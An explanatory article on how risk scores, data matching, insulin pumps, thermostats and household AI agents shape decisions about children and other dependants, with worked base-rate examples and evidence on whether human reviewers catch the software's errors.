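# Autonomous AI decisions in child welfare and family care: safeguards, human approval and the risks to dependants

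## What do these systems decide, and who can stop them?

Welfare agencies, hospitals and families increasingly use software to make or shape decisions about dependants, people who rely on others for care. Most dependants are children, and some are disabled or older adults. A guardian is the parent or other adult with legal authority to decide on a dependant's behalf. Guardians, caseworkers and doctors used to make these decisions, with a judge involved when they disagreed or a child was in danger. Software now plays a part in the decisions each of them makes. Often it only advises, but sometimes it stops a payment or changes a dose before the guardian has said anything.

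Four examples show the range of these decisions. When someone reports possible child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a statistical tool uses the family's public records to produce a score from 1 to 20, which helps call screeners decide whether to investigate (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). In Britain, the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), suspended thousands of families' Child Benefit because travel records suggested that the claimant had left the country (National Audit Office, *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error*, 2026). *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes Among Youth With New‐Onset Type 1 Diabetes* (DeSalvo, Linde and colleagues, 2026) describes a pump that changes a diabetic child's insulin every five minutes. A Google thermostat automatically lowers the heating when it infers that nobody is home.

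### Four roles for software

In the mildest role, software produces a score, a recommendation or a draft, and nothing follows until a person acts on it. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the county's model this way, as support for professional judgement and not a replacement for it. A proposal can still influence the decision. When the score is high enough, the county's application preselects "investigate", and a supervisor who disagrees has to change it. The department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff agreed with these defaults 61% of the time between December 2016 and November 2018.

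A veto is the power to block an action. People can veto a system, as when a supervisor overrules a score or a parent switches off a pump, but software can also be used to veto people. HMRC's suspension of Child Benefit was a veto of this kind, although it was officially called an enquiry. A parent who claims the benefit has told the state that the family lives in Britain. HMRC set that statement aside because of a travel record, and the parent had to produce evidence to get the money back.

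Xcel Energy, a power company, did something similar to about 22,000 customers in Colorado during a heatwave in 2022. They had joined a voluntary scheme that rewarded them for letting the company adjust their air conditioning. According to KOA's *Power Company Took Over Customers' Thermostats Due To Energy Emergency* (2022), this was the first time in the scheme's six years that Xcel also prevented customers from changing the setting back. The lockout lasted for hours, 10News reported, and some customers complained of 88°F indoors. The thermostats were enforcing Xcel's decision, so it is worth asking who made the decision whenever software blocks someone.

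An insulin pump is an example of a system that acts within limits. The user, or a parent, sets a target for blood glucose between 110 and 150 milligrams per decilitre, and the pump adjusts the insulin to stay near it without further approval. DeSalvo and colleagues followed 74 young people at one Texas hospital, whose pumps spent a median of 97% of the time in this automated mode. At mealtimes the pump also proposes a dose, which the user decides whether to take. Overrides, in which the user departs from the software's recommendation, were uncommon, with a median rate between 2% and 4% depending on the age group.

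Software acts freely when a person gives it a goal and leaves it to choose the steps. A household assistant told to keep the home comfortable and the children on schedule would be acting freely if it controlled the heating, the calendar and a bank card and nobody had set limits on how it may use them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and treats permission to see data as different from permission to act. For example, permission to read the school calendar lets an assistant check when a child finishes school, while permission to edit it also lets the assistant cancel the pick-up.

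### Approval before, during and after the act

Prior approval means that a named person must agree before the software carries out a proposed action. One example is Family Steward, a household assistant on trial in a small pilot in Northern Virginia. Its maker says it compares options and drafts plans but will not book anything, message anyone or change a calendar until an approved adult agrees.

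Under monitoring, the software acts while a person watches and can step in. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, call this "human-on-the-loop". They use "human-in-the-loop" when people are actively involved in the decision itself, and "human-in-command" when people keep ultimate authority over the system. They recommend monitoring for low-risk systems. An insulin pump that adjusts its own doses is not low-risk, because a wrong dose can be dangerous, but nobody could approve an adjustment every five minutes, day and night. People therefore give their approval earlier, when a regulator clears the device and the family and clinic then set the target. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, has cleared software of this kind for people with type 1 diabetes from the age of two.

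Monitoring also depends on the person noticing in time. Government Technology reported that a Texas mother turned the temperature down before napping with her infant daughter. An energy-saving scheme raised it again remotely, and the house reached almost 80°F. The alert arrived on her phone after the two had woken up sweating. PolitiFact explained that customers in a comparable scheme in Austin could cancel a change by resetting the thermostat, but that is of little use to someone who is asleep.

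Review after the event covers appeals, complaints and audits. Families in HMRC's first rollout had only this kind of safeguard, so parents could contest a decision only after the payment had stopped. The National Audit Office reports that since March 2026 HMRC has given claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it suspends a payment. This is a considerable improvement, but still some way from prior approval, because a parent who never sees the letter can still lose the payment. Prior approval, monitoring and review can be told apart by what happens when nobody responds. Under prior approval the action does not happen, under monitoring it goes ahead, and under review it has already happened and stands until someone objects.

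### Who holds the power to stop it

The right person to ask depends on the decision. Guardians normally make decisions at home and decide on treatment with a clinician. At the Texas hospital, staff presented each commercially available insulin system to the family, who chose which one to start, if any. Child protection cannot work this way, because a parent suspected of neglect cannot reasonably decide whether the county investigates. The call screener and the supervisor decide whether to investigate, and a judge decides whether to remove the child.

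The dependant may also have some power to stop the system. Unlike a toddler, a teenager who carries the pump's controller can turn off automated mode. Many disabled and older adults keep full legal authority over their own affairs while a carer manages their devices, so the carer can block the system's decisions in practice but may have no legal authority to do so.

In a household, account settings determine much of who controls what, often without any discussion. Home Assistant, a program for running home devices, lets regular users control the home but allows only administrators to change its settings, which its makers say helps keep children and visitors safe. Accounts also affect how a system detects whether anyone is home. Google's *How Home/Away Assist uses your phone’s location* explains that the system can do this using the phones of people with an account. A small child or a frail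 grandparent may have neither a phone nor an account, and would have to rely on the devices sensing that someone is still there.

### How a risk model reaches a score

A predictive risk model uses patterns in past cases to estimate how likely a chosen outcome is in a new one. Its developers choose the outcome, then collect past cases whose outcomes are known, along with the facts that were on file when the original decision was due. During training, a program works out which weighting of those facts best separates the cases that had the outcome from those that did not. For a new family, the model applies the same weighting and returns a probability, which the agency may convert to a simpler scale. Allegheny's developers used nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014, with 800 data features available for the analysis. The current model estimates the probability of a court-ordered removal from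 the home within two years of the report.

The first Allegheny model also predicted whether someone would report the family again, but the county dropped this outcome because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Removal is a better guide, but it still records what officials and a judge did. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the score on its web page as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, which is not quite the same as the likelihood of removal. Some harm never comes to a court's attention, and a court may remove a child who would have been safe at home.

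A probability affects a decision only after someone picks a threshold, the score at which the agency starts to treat a case differently. In Allegheny, the high-risk rule applies to scores of 18 or higher if a child under 16 lives in the household, and the low-risk rule applies to scores from 1 to 12 if every child is at least seven. Managers set these thresholds and can change them. Lowering the threshold for investigation identifies more children in danger but also sends investigators to more families in which nothing is wrong.

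A false positive is a case that the system flags although the predicted problem is absent. How many of them a model produces depends partly on the base rate, which is how common the outcome is in the whole group before anyone makes a prediction. Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the share of true cases that the model flags, and *f* the share of other cases that it flags wrongly. Then:

share of flags that are correct = (*b* × *s*) ÷ (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

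Suppose a model flags 80% of families with the problem it is meant to detect and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If 100 of 1,000 families have the problem, it flags 80 families correctly and 90 wrongly, so a little under half of its flags are right. If 20 have it, the model flags 16 correctly and 98 wrongly, so 14% of its flags are right. The share falls only because the problem is rarer. A caseworker who knows only that the model "catches 80%" will trust a flag far too much.

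A false-positive rate means little until the reader knows which outcome the researchers counted. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites a California study that compared a predictive model with the manual checklist already in use. Of the 7% of children whom the model rated at highest risk, 74.9% entered foster care, against 50.3% of an equally large group picked out by the checklist. The model predicted foster care placement better, although about one flag in four was still a false positive. But only 33.0% of the children it flagged had a substantiated allegation of abuse, so by that measure about two flags in three were false.

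### What people call "AI"

Much of the software in this field contains no trained model. *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, a brief from AUTO-WELF, a research project covering eight European countries, describes systems ranging from static decision trees to predictive risk scoring and large language models. The differences matter because each kind of system fails differently.

Fixed rules are conditions that a person has written down. A benefits system might stop a payment when a child turns 16 unless the parent confirms that the child is still in full-time education. If the result is wrong, the rule or the recorded facts must be wrong, and an official can usually find out which.

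Data matching compares two sets of records to find people whose entries appear to conflict. HMRC's exercise compared travel data with benefit claims, without using a model to estimate anyone's honesty. The errors came largely from gaps in the records. Airline data, for example, capture an intention to travel, so someone who cancels a trip may still appear to have left. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), reported that of about 23,700 closed cases, some 14,400 claimants, or roughly three in five, were eligible after all. He also put losses from error and fraud at 2% of Child Benefit spending. That figure is a share of money and covers all causes, so it does not show how many claimants have moved abroad and cannot serve as the base rate.

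An insulin pump runs a control algorithm that takes a glucose reading, predicts how the level will change, corrects the dose and starts again. The main danger is missing or inaccurate information. The review *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* explains that most commercial systems still need the user to announce meals, and people forget or misjudge what they have eaten.

A large language model produces text, so in social work it can summarise a file, transcribe a visit or draft a case note. It typically errs by writing fluent sentences that the facts do not support. An AI agent is usually a language model with access to other software or devices, which lets it make a booking, send a message or adjust a thermostat. Georgetown Law's *Data and Automation in Child Welfare*, a reading list that is sharply critical of these tools, includes research that distinguishes "automated" from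 "augmented" decisions. In an augmented decision, a worker sees the tool's output but still decides. Families cannot tell from the label "AI" alone which kind of decision they are facing.

### Where things stand

Most systems used in the care of dependants advise people or act within narrow limits, and systems that act freely are rare. Even insulin pumps, which have more independence than almost anything else in daily use, are tightly limited. *Real-world evaluation of safety and efficacy of AHCL systems in young children* notes that the two systems approved for very young children adjust the background flow of insulin but give no automatic correction doses. This is most likely to change in the home. Axios' *AI moves into family life* (2026) describes household AI that has begun to remember, anticipate and increasingly act, and quotes a founder in the field as saying that cost and technical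 knowledge are hardly a barrier any more.

| Area | Typical system | Role | Who approves | How easily a mistake is undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of abuse or neglect | Predictive risk model | Proposes, at times with a default | Call screener and supervisor; a court for removal | The agency can close a needless investigation, but a missed danger may cost a child dearly |
| Child benefits | Data matching and fixed rules | Blocks payment | The agency; the parent supplies proof | The agency can backdate the money, though not the weeks without it |
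| Social work records | Large language model | Proposes a draft | Social worker | Easily before the worker signs; with difficulty once others rely on the record |
| Insulin | Control algorithm | Acts within limits; proposes meal doses | Guardian and clinician, after a regulator clears the device | The pump can reduce later doses but cannot take back insulin already given |
| Heating and cooling | Fixed rules, with sensors or remote control | Acts within limits; occasionally blocks | Account holder, or a power company under contract | Usually at once, by hand, if someone able to do it is awake and at home |
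| Household planning | AI agent | Proposes; acts after approval | An adult in the household | Easily for a calendar entry, less so for a message or a paid booking |

The last column reflects the surrounding rules as much as the software. In Allegheny, for instance, the tool is used for less severe referrals, such as neglect and truancy. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) notes that investigating these referrals cannot put anyone on the state's abuse registry, although the agency can still open a case on the family. HMRC reinstated eligible parents' awards and backdated their payments, according to Marks, but any parent who had missed rent in the meantime still had to deal with the landlord.

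## How does a risk score lead to a decision about a family?

Suppose a teacher in Pittsburgh calls Allegheny County's child abuse hotline about an eight-year-old boy who keeps coming to school hungry and in dirty clothes. He lives with his mother and his three-year-old sister. The family is invented, but the county's documents describe how it would handle the teacher's report.

### From the phone call to the score

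The call screener first classifies the report as one of two kinds, which Pennsylvania treats differently. The county must investigate "CPS" referrals, which need an urgent response, often overlap with police or medical inquiries, and lead to a finding on whether abuse occurred (Allegheny County Department of Human Services [DHS], 2024). "GPS" referrals include those about a risk of harm, and the county may investigate or dismiss them. The screening tool is for GPS referrals, which made up 79% of all referrals in 2017, according to DHS.

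The teacher's report would probably be a GPS referral. According to NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*, the tool covers neglect ranging from inadequate housing to poor hygiene, while physical and sexual abuse go to a separate investigation without a score. The county therefore uses its model on the reports where staff have the most discretion and where neglect is often hardest to tell from poverty.

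Next, the screener confirms the teacher's account with her, checks it against official data, and adds any other relevant members of the household. If the mother's boyfriend has moved in, his name goes on the referral. The screener then looks up the names in the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from different public services. StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* mentions behavioural health records and court records among the sources. The score can therefore depend on who is named in the referral, so a boyfriend with a long history in these records might raise it, but only if somebody mentions him.

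Once the referral is complete, the screener runs the tool to get a score. The model uses administrative records, so the screener has to separately weigh what the teacher saw. A family that has had little contact with public services has few records for the model to use, however worrying the call.

A screener who sees a single score may also not know which risk it measures. The first version of the tool gave each child one score for the risk of placement in foster care and another for the risk that someone would report the family again, but it showed the screener only the highest of these scores. In an example from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, an older child scores 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, a younger child scores 7 and 11, and the screener sees 15. That score measured the risk of another report, but a screener could easily have read it as the risk of removal.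 The county later dropped the re-referral model, which removed this confusion.

### From the score to a decision

If the boy's family scores 19, the rules that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services set out in April 2024 place the report under the high-risk protocol. The screener sees that label instead of a number, so an 18 and a 20 look the same. The application has already selected "investigate", but the county says supervisors regularly change the selection.

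A score of 15 would not preselect a decision, and the screener would weigh it with everything else in the report. A score of 9 would preselect dismissal if the household had only older children, but the boy's three-year-old sister is too young for the low-risk protocol, so the screener would still have to make a choice. Presumably the county did not want software to suggest dismissing a report about a toddler.

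These protocols are policies applied to the model's score, and the county has changed them over time. County leaders drove the changes, which were also informed by staff and the county's own data analysis. The same family with the same score could therefore face a different default in a different year. Understanding the tool's effect on families requires knowing the policy as well as the model, but the county's web page about the tool does not list the thresholds.

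Once someone decides to investigate, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score. This is sensible because an investigator who knew that the family had scored 19 might interpret an untidy kitchen differently. The investigator may find a mother who has lost her job and needs help with food, or something much worse, and has to judge the situation without the model.

The score therefore directly affects one decision, whether to investigate. That decision matters a great deal to the family, since an investigation brings a stranger into the home to ask how the mother raises her children. A wrong decision not to investigate can leave the children in an unsafe home.

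Before the county had the model, it used no assessment tool. Screeners had to review the relevant records themselves, but they could not efficiently find and make sense of everything, and different screeners decided similar cases differently. The county reports that screeners sent almost half of the lowest-risk cases for investigation and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. After the county introduced the tool, investigations shifted towards families with high scores.

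In these figures, "lowest-risk" means lowest-risk according to the model. For the period before the tool was introduced, researchers calculated the score that each family would have received. The comparison shows that the tool changed which families the county investigates. It is evidence of better choices only if the score is a good measure of danger.

### New York and Los Angeles

New York City uses its model later, after an investigation has begun. The city's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) has used the model since May 2018. According to New York City's *LL35* (2025), an annual disclosure of the city's algorithmic tools, the model scores every child in an active investigation at around day 10. Each investigation gets the score of its highest-risk child, and a quality assurance unit reviews the highest-scoring cases. The unit can review about 3,000 of roughly 50,000 investigations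 a year, or 6%, according to New York City's *LL35* (2024).

Unlike Allegheny's model, New York's scores families who are already under investigation, so a high score cannot start an investigation but can make it more intensive. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) reports that a review by the specialist team can lead to home visits, calls to teachers and relatives, or consultations with outside experts. According to Defector, an American news site, ACS argues that the algorithms do not need public oversight because they only prioritise cases for employees to review. Employees do make the decisions, but a score that leads ACS to call a child's teacher has already affected the family.

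The Markup obtained documents showing that the model uses 279 variables. Some are unsurprising, such as the family's past involvement with ACS. Others are largely beyond a parent's control, including the neighbourhood, the mother's age, and the number and ages of the child's siblings. The model also uses the parent's physical and mental health.

Some of these variables can be defended as a way to choose which files a reviewer should open. That choice depends on prediction, and a fact can help predict harm without being anyone's fault. The same fact would be poor evidence against a particular mother, but a reviewer who opens a file because of its score may already expect to find something wrong.

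Defector reports that a family's past involvement with ACS counts toward its risk score even when ACS found no abuse or neglect. In 2023, ACS could not substantiate almost 80% of its cases, so thousands of families have a record of an investigation that found nothing, and that record becomes part of the calculation if someone reports them again, even mistakenly.

According to The Markup, the model is based on cases from 2013 and 2014 in which a child was severely harmed. The city's disclosure defines the predicted "severe harm" more narrowly, as a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. This outcome is closer to physical danger than the court-ordered removal predicted by Allegheny's model, but it still depends on ACS discovering the abuse and concluding that it happened. The city also reported that it did not update the model in 2024, about ten years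 after those cases. New York City's *LL35* (2026) lists six algorithmic tools at ACS, so the model is no longer the agency's only one.

Los Angeles County abandoned its first risk-scoring project, Project AURA, because of false alarms. Years later it tried a separate tool, the Risk Stratification Model, in three offices of its child welfare department. Project Milk Carton's *The Number that Knocks* (2026), an investigative newsletter series generally critical of these tools, reports that by late 2024 the county had announced improvements in child safety and decided to adopt the model permanently and expand it. The county was reporting on its own pilot, so its announcement is weaker evidence than an independent trial.

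### Why most flags can be wrong

The low base rate of severe harm explains much of what went wrong with AURA. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 children known to an agency, 100 will be severely harmed. A model finds 60 of the 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900.

| | Will be severely harmed | Will not be | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 495 | 555 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,405 | 9,445 |
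| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The model wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 safe children, or 495. It flags 60 of the 100 children in real danger and misses the other 40. Only 60 of its 555 flags, or 11%, are therefore correct, so a caseworker who visits a flagged family should expect to find that the child is not in real danger.

The model is still useful for deciding which cases an experienced person looks at first. An agency with time to review 555 cases will find five or six of the 100 children if it picks cases at random, and 60 if it reviews the ones the model flags. But a flag doesn't justify removing a child, because an agency that removed every flagged child would be wrong about eight times for each time it was right.

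Adjusting the threshold cannot solve this. Suppose the agency lowers it until the model flags 80 of the 100 children in danger and wrongly flags 15% of the others. Of the 1,565 flags, 5% are now correct. The agency finds 20 more children in danger but adds 990 false alarms. That may well be worthwhile if a flag means that a supervisor spends twenty minutes with the file, but hardly if it means that a caseworker visits the family's home. If the agency has no additional staff, the extra flags also take time away from the cases that need it most.

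Los Angeles faced this problem with AURA, which the county developed with the software company SAS. According to Project Milk Carton's account of the county's figures, the pilot, completed in October 2014, identified 171 cases at the highest risk and produced 3,829 false positives. If all 171 were correct, about 4% of the flags were right. In a 2017 report, the county said that so many alerts threatened to overwhelm a system that could not respond to them effectively. By then the county was no longer pursuing the project.

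An overall accuracy rate can hide the same weakness. In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) trained 14 models to predict whether children would return to their birth parents, using records from a Midwestern agency that works to reunite families. The most accurate model used scores from a questionnaire on parenting attitudes and was right 86.4% of the time, but it identified only 16.7% of the children who did not go home. Most families in the data were reunited, so a model could be right about most cases while missing most of those that ended in separation. The study was small, with at most 277 families in any dataset, and it tested standard assessments and caseworkers' notes, whereas Allegheny's model uses linked public records. The results are weak evidence of how good Allegheny's model is, but they show why it is important to check how often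 a model identifies the rarer outcome as well as its overall accuracy.

### When the scores went wrong

Illinois had a worse experience with Rapid Safety Feedback, a tool that Eckerd, a Florida non-profit, marketed with a private technology company. The state's child welfare department signed a $366,000 contract for it in May 2016, without competitive bidding. The tool searched the department's case files and scored each child from 1 to 100 for the probability of death or serious injury. Project Milk Carton, drawing on reporting by the *Chicago Tribune*, says the tool gave more than 4,100 children a probability of 90% or more, and 369 children under nine a probability of 100%.

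A probability can be checked later against what happened. If a tool gives each of 100 children a 90% chance of serious injury, about 90 of them should suffer one. Statisticians call a tool calibrated when its probabilities match outcomes in this way. If the Illinois figures had been sound, at least 3,690 of the 4,100 children would have died or suffered serious injury. No set of case files could justify treating that outcome as certain for 369 young children.

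If a badly calibrated tool still ranks cases sensibly, an agency can ignore the percentages and start with the highest-ranked cases. This was difficult in Illinois because thousands of children were at the top of the list. The tool also failed to give high-risk ratings to some children whose deaths made headlines. The department's director, B.J. Walker, ended the programme in December 2017 because it was not reliably identifying the cases that mattered most.

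A four-year-old girl in Mie Prefecture, Japan, died in 2023 after the local child guidance centre decided not to take her into protective custody. Japanese newspapers reported that the prefecture's AI system had put the need for custody at 39%. A person made the decision, and it is impossible to know what the staff would have done without the figure. But 39% should not have reassured anyone, because if it meant what it appeared to mean, about two in five children with that score needed protection. People can easily read a number below 50% as a "no", but an agency that considers a child's death much worse than a needless stay in care should act on probabilities far below that.

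In 2025, Japan's national Children and Families Agency shelved a tool it had been developing at a cost of about ¥1 billion. The *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported that about 60% of the tool's judgements were wrong in a test on 100 past cases. The problem was found before any child guidance centre used the tool, which is much better than discovering it during use, as Illinois did.

### The case for the models

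Supporters of predictive models argue that they improve on the tools agencies would otherwise use. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the part of the US health department that funds child welfare, made this argument in a March 2026 issue brief, *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*. According to the brief, most American agencies assess risk with forms that workers fill in by hand, using fixed questions and weights. ACF considers these forms slow, prone to human error and influence, and barely predictive. A statistical model uses information already in the agency's files, produces a result at once and treats identical records identically.

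The brief proposes that agencies could also use models beyond the hotline to supervise investigations, monitor children who stay at home, choose cases for quality checks, assign staff, recruit and keep foster carers, and match carers with children. It makes a more careful claim about the evidence, that trials and other studies indicate the tools "have the potential" to improve safety, save time and reduce disparities.

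It is fair to compare predictive models with existing methods, and critics sometimes neglect to do so. A screener having a bad day can harm a family as much as a bad model can, and the screener's intuition can't be audited. Erin Dalton, the director of Allegheny's human services department, told StateScoop that intuition is not very good for making this kind of decision. Her department has to make more than 80 of them a day. Moon and colleagues' results are also evidence against the assessment forms, since scores from two widely used ones did little to identify the families who stayed apart. But the researchers drew a different conclusion from ACF's and recommended moving away from predictive algorithms altogether.

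The model in the California study outperformed the checklist, but most of its flags were still false positives when judged by substantiated abuse. It is therefore a better way to choose which cases to review, but its score does not justify acting before someone has reviewed the case.

A better test compares families whose workers have the tool with similar families whose workers do not. Jason Baron, an economist at Duke University, ran a randomised trial in Northampton, Pennsylvania, where a model flagged particular families to workers and supervisors. He told StateScoop that fewer children in the group with the model were reported again, which he takes as a sign of improved safety. Because the trial assigned families to groups at random, it provides much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. But Allegheny dropped re-referral as an outcome from its own model, and it would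 help to know whether the children were also hurt less often.

Few agencies use these models so far. Representatives of 21 state and local agencies attended an ACF meeting on the subject in December 2025, but StateScoop reported that only four of the states represented had counties using the technology. In May, ACF (2026) announced $6 million in grants to pilot predictive analytics, saying that counties had tested promising uses and that it wanted states to adopt them on a larger scale. ACF argues that models can keep families together as well as separate them, because an agency that recognises low-risk families can leave them out of the system.

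StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* lists the grant winners, chosen from twenty applicants: Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the Muscogee Creek Nation and the District of Columbia. Each receives roughly $600,000 for a three-year project starting on September 30. Some will use models to sort hotline calls, and others will work on foster placements or caseworkers' paperwork. Alex Adams, the head of ACF, said all the projects focus on "decision support, not decision making".

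Allegheny's tool shows why that distinction needs more detail, because it is decision support but also preselects an answer. A worker's freedom to disagree depends on the default, the time available and what happens to someone who wrongly overrides a high score. The term "decision support" covers none of this, so the new projects will have to settle it in their own rules. They must also establish governance and quality checks, train staff, involve communities and evaluate the results. Each project has a modest budget for this work, about $200,000 a year, although ACF also offers to match 50% of certain state costs. Project Milk Carton reports that two more rounds of applications will follow, in June 2027 and June 2028.

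### Matching children with foster homes

Indiana plans to use a model for a different kind of decision, matching children with compatible foster families. In August 2026 the state announced its grant and promised predictive risk models in Indiana Department of Child Services' *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026), which does not mention foster placements. The details come from a small local outlet, Focal News, whose *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026), published in December, reports that the state will spend three years developing the algorithm.

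The algorithm would look for patterns in past placements that went well and try to reproduce them. Foster parents and staff would see the results in a new interface, and staff could reject any match that seemed unsuitable. Harmony Gist, the department's chief of staff, said the project would probably use AI at some point, although internal rules on confidential information currently restrict its use. She said the current method relies on unstructured intuition. At one non-profit that places children for the state, staff search a large spreadsheet by hand.

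Nearly 11,500 Indiana children were living outside their homes in October 2026, and the number of foster homes has fallen faster than the number of children. In 2025, 228 children spent more than 23 hours in a department office because of the shortage, some of them sleeping on cots. A faster search for foster homes could spare some children a night in an office, but it could not create a home where none is available, and matching makes no difference when only one family has a free bed.

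A mistake in matching also has different consequences from one at the hotline, because the child is already in care and the algorithm does not affect whether the family stays together. A poor match may cause the placement to break down, forcing the child to move again. A person can catch some poor matches in advance, for example by noticing that a proposed home is an hour from the child's school.

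The developers will also have to define a successful placement. If they measure success by how long a placement lasts, the algorithm may favour homes with long stays, including those where an unhappy child has nowhere else to go. If they measure it by the absence of complaints, the algorithm may favour homes where nobody asks the child about problems. The files also record only how a child fared in the home the caseworker chose, not how the child would have fared elsewhere, so an algorithm trained on these choices may learn to repeat them.

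### Does the model predict harm or removal?

Risk scores are disputed largely because nobody has a complete record of which children come to harm, since much abuse and neglect happens in private. But agencies do have detailed records of their own actions, so developers train their models to predict a proxy, a recorded event that stands in for harm. Moon and colleagues give re-referral and placement in foster care as typical examples.

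The objection is that these events depend on the agency as well as on the parents. Richard Wexler, director of the campaign group National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, calls the models self-fulfilling prophecies. Defector quotes his argument about families whose poverty was mistaken for neglect. A year later they are still poor, so an official may well make the same mistake again. The model that flagged such a family then appears to have been right, although it only predicted that the error would be repeated.

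The hungry boy in Pittsburgh shows how this could work. If his mother cannot afford enough food, the school may report her this year and again next year, and each report adds to the county's records. If a judge eventually removes him, the model's prediction comes true, whether or not a grocery allowance would have solved the problem. This is a realistic worry. StateScoop cites a United Nations report finding that more than 75% of American children placed in foster care are there because of neglect allegations, many of which stem from conditions such as unstable housing or a lack of food.

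One of the developers' replies is that removal is a demanding standard, because a judge has to order it. Judges presumably do so most often when a child is in serious danger. Allegheny also hides the score from investigators, which helps because a high score then cannot directly influence the official who recommends removal, or the judge. The score can still affect removal indirectly, since the county is more likely to remove a child if it has investigated the family.

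The most important reply to the concern that the model only reflects the county's own habits is evidence from outside the agency. Allegheny County DHS (2019) compared children's placement scores with selected injuries recorded by hospitals. Hospitals treat injuries regardless of the county's view of the parents, so if children with high scores are injured more often, the scores must reflect more than the county's habits. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the development team, and her co-researchers also examined the association between risk scores and later hospital visits.

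Moon and colleagues are not fully persuaded, because an agency is likely to step in once it considers a family high-risk, and this affects what happens afterwards. Successful help would prevent injuries and make the model look worse than it is, while close supervision might send more children to a doctor for minor injuries and make it look better. A randomised trial avoids much of this problem by testing how the tool affects children, whatever the score measures. One in Larimer County, Colorado, counted hospital admissions for injuries, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that the tool there reduced the gap between Black and white children by 56%.

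Baron describes the models more modestly than many of their supporters do. He says that a high score means only that the child is very likely to be removed within two years, and that it is not an instruction to remove the child. This description is accurate, and it would be better than the reference to harm on Allegheny's web page. An Allegheny County Department of Human Services summary of an independent ethical review says the tool is ethically appropriate largely because it is more accurate than earlier methods. The value of that accuracy depends on whether the tool is better at predicting removal or harm.

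Hospital records are good evidence that the scores are related to physical danger. They are less informative about neglect, which Allegheny's tool mostly screens for, because a child who is hungry, dirty or often alone can suffer for years without an injury that a hospital would record. The county has no independent measure of harm to check these children's scores against, and the judgement still depends largely on what people such as the teacher notice and what an investigator finds in the home.

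## Does human approval catch the machine's mistakes?

Agencies usually defend a risk score by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, which is reassuring only if that person notices when the score is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should have raised doubts. A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake and override a sound recommendation, leaving the family worse off than it would have been without the review.

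*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out three standards for human oversight, each harder to meet than the last. The first is that a person can take over when the system fails, the second is that the person can detect and correct its errors, and the third is that the two together outperform either alone. Child protection offers unusually direct evidence on the second and third standards because agencies record both the system's score and the worker's decision.

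### When the scores were wrong

Some of the earliest evidence comes from a technical fault in the screening tool that Allegheny County introduced in 2016. The county later discovered that the fault had miscalculated some of the model's inputs, so call screeners had seen wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) treated the fault as a natural experiment. They found that screeners' decisions moved closer to the model's recommendations after the tool was introduced, but that screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong.

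The county found the fault only later, so the screeners were probably reacting to a mismatch between the score and the caller's account or the family's records. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, add that the fault affected a small fraction of referrals and that the displayed score was generally close to the correct one. The accident is therefore good evidence that people can resist a faulty score, but little evidence of how they would cope with large or widespread errors.

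*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), which examines the same fault, found no evidence that experienced workers compensated for the errors any better than newer colleagues. It also found that experienced workers were far more likely to send a referral for investigation, even at the same score and after allowing for other features of the case. A family's chance of an investigation therefore still depended partly on who took the call.

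Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, interviewed the Allegheny screeners and compared their actual decisions with those the model would have made alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was smaller when workers could override the score. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never designed the tool to run without people. That is true, but comparing the two is still the right way to judge what the people add.

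### Trials with and without the score

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial (sample of 4,681) in a county whose tool resembles Allegheny's. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, the team could also open the tool's score. Workers did not have to open it and could decide either way, but they opened it in at least 73% of decisions.

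Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of reports in both groups. This difference is stronger evidence than a change in the agency's own figures because the injury data come from hospital records.

The teams improved by shifting investigations away from children in better health and towards children who were coming to harm. They were not simply obeying the score, since they investigated no more of the high-scoring children than they did without it. Judging by their notes, they seem to have paid more attention to facts the model did not cover well, such as who belonged to the household and what had recently changed there. The improvement was concentrated in complicated cases, including those in which workers had said they were unsure. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers some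 effort in searching a family's history and left them more time to think about the current report.

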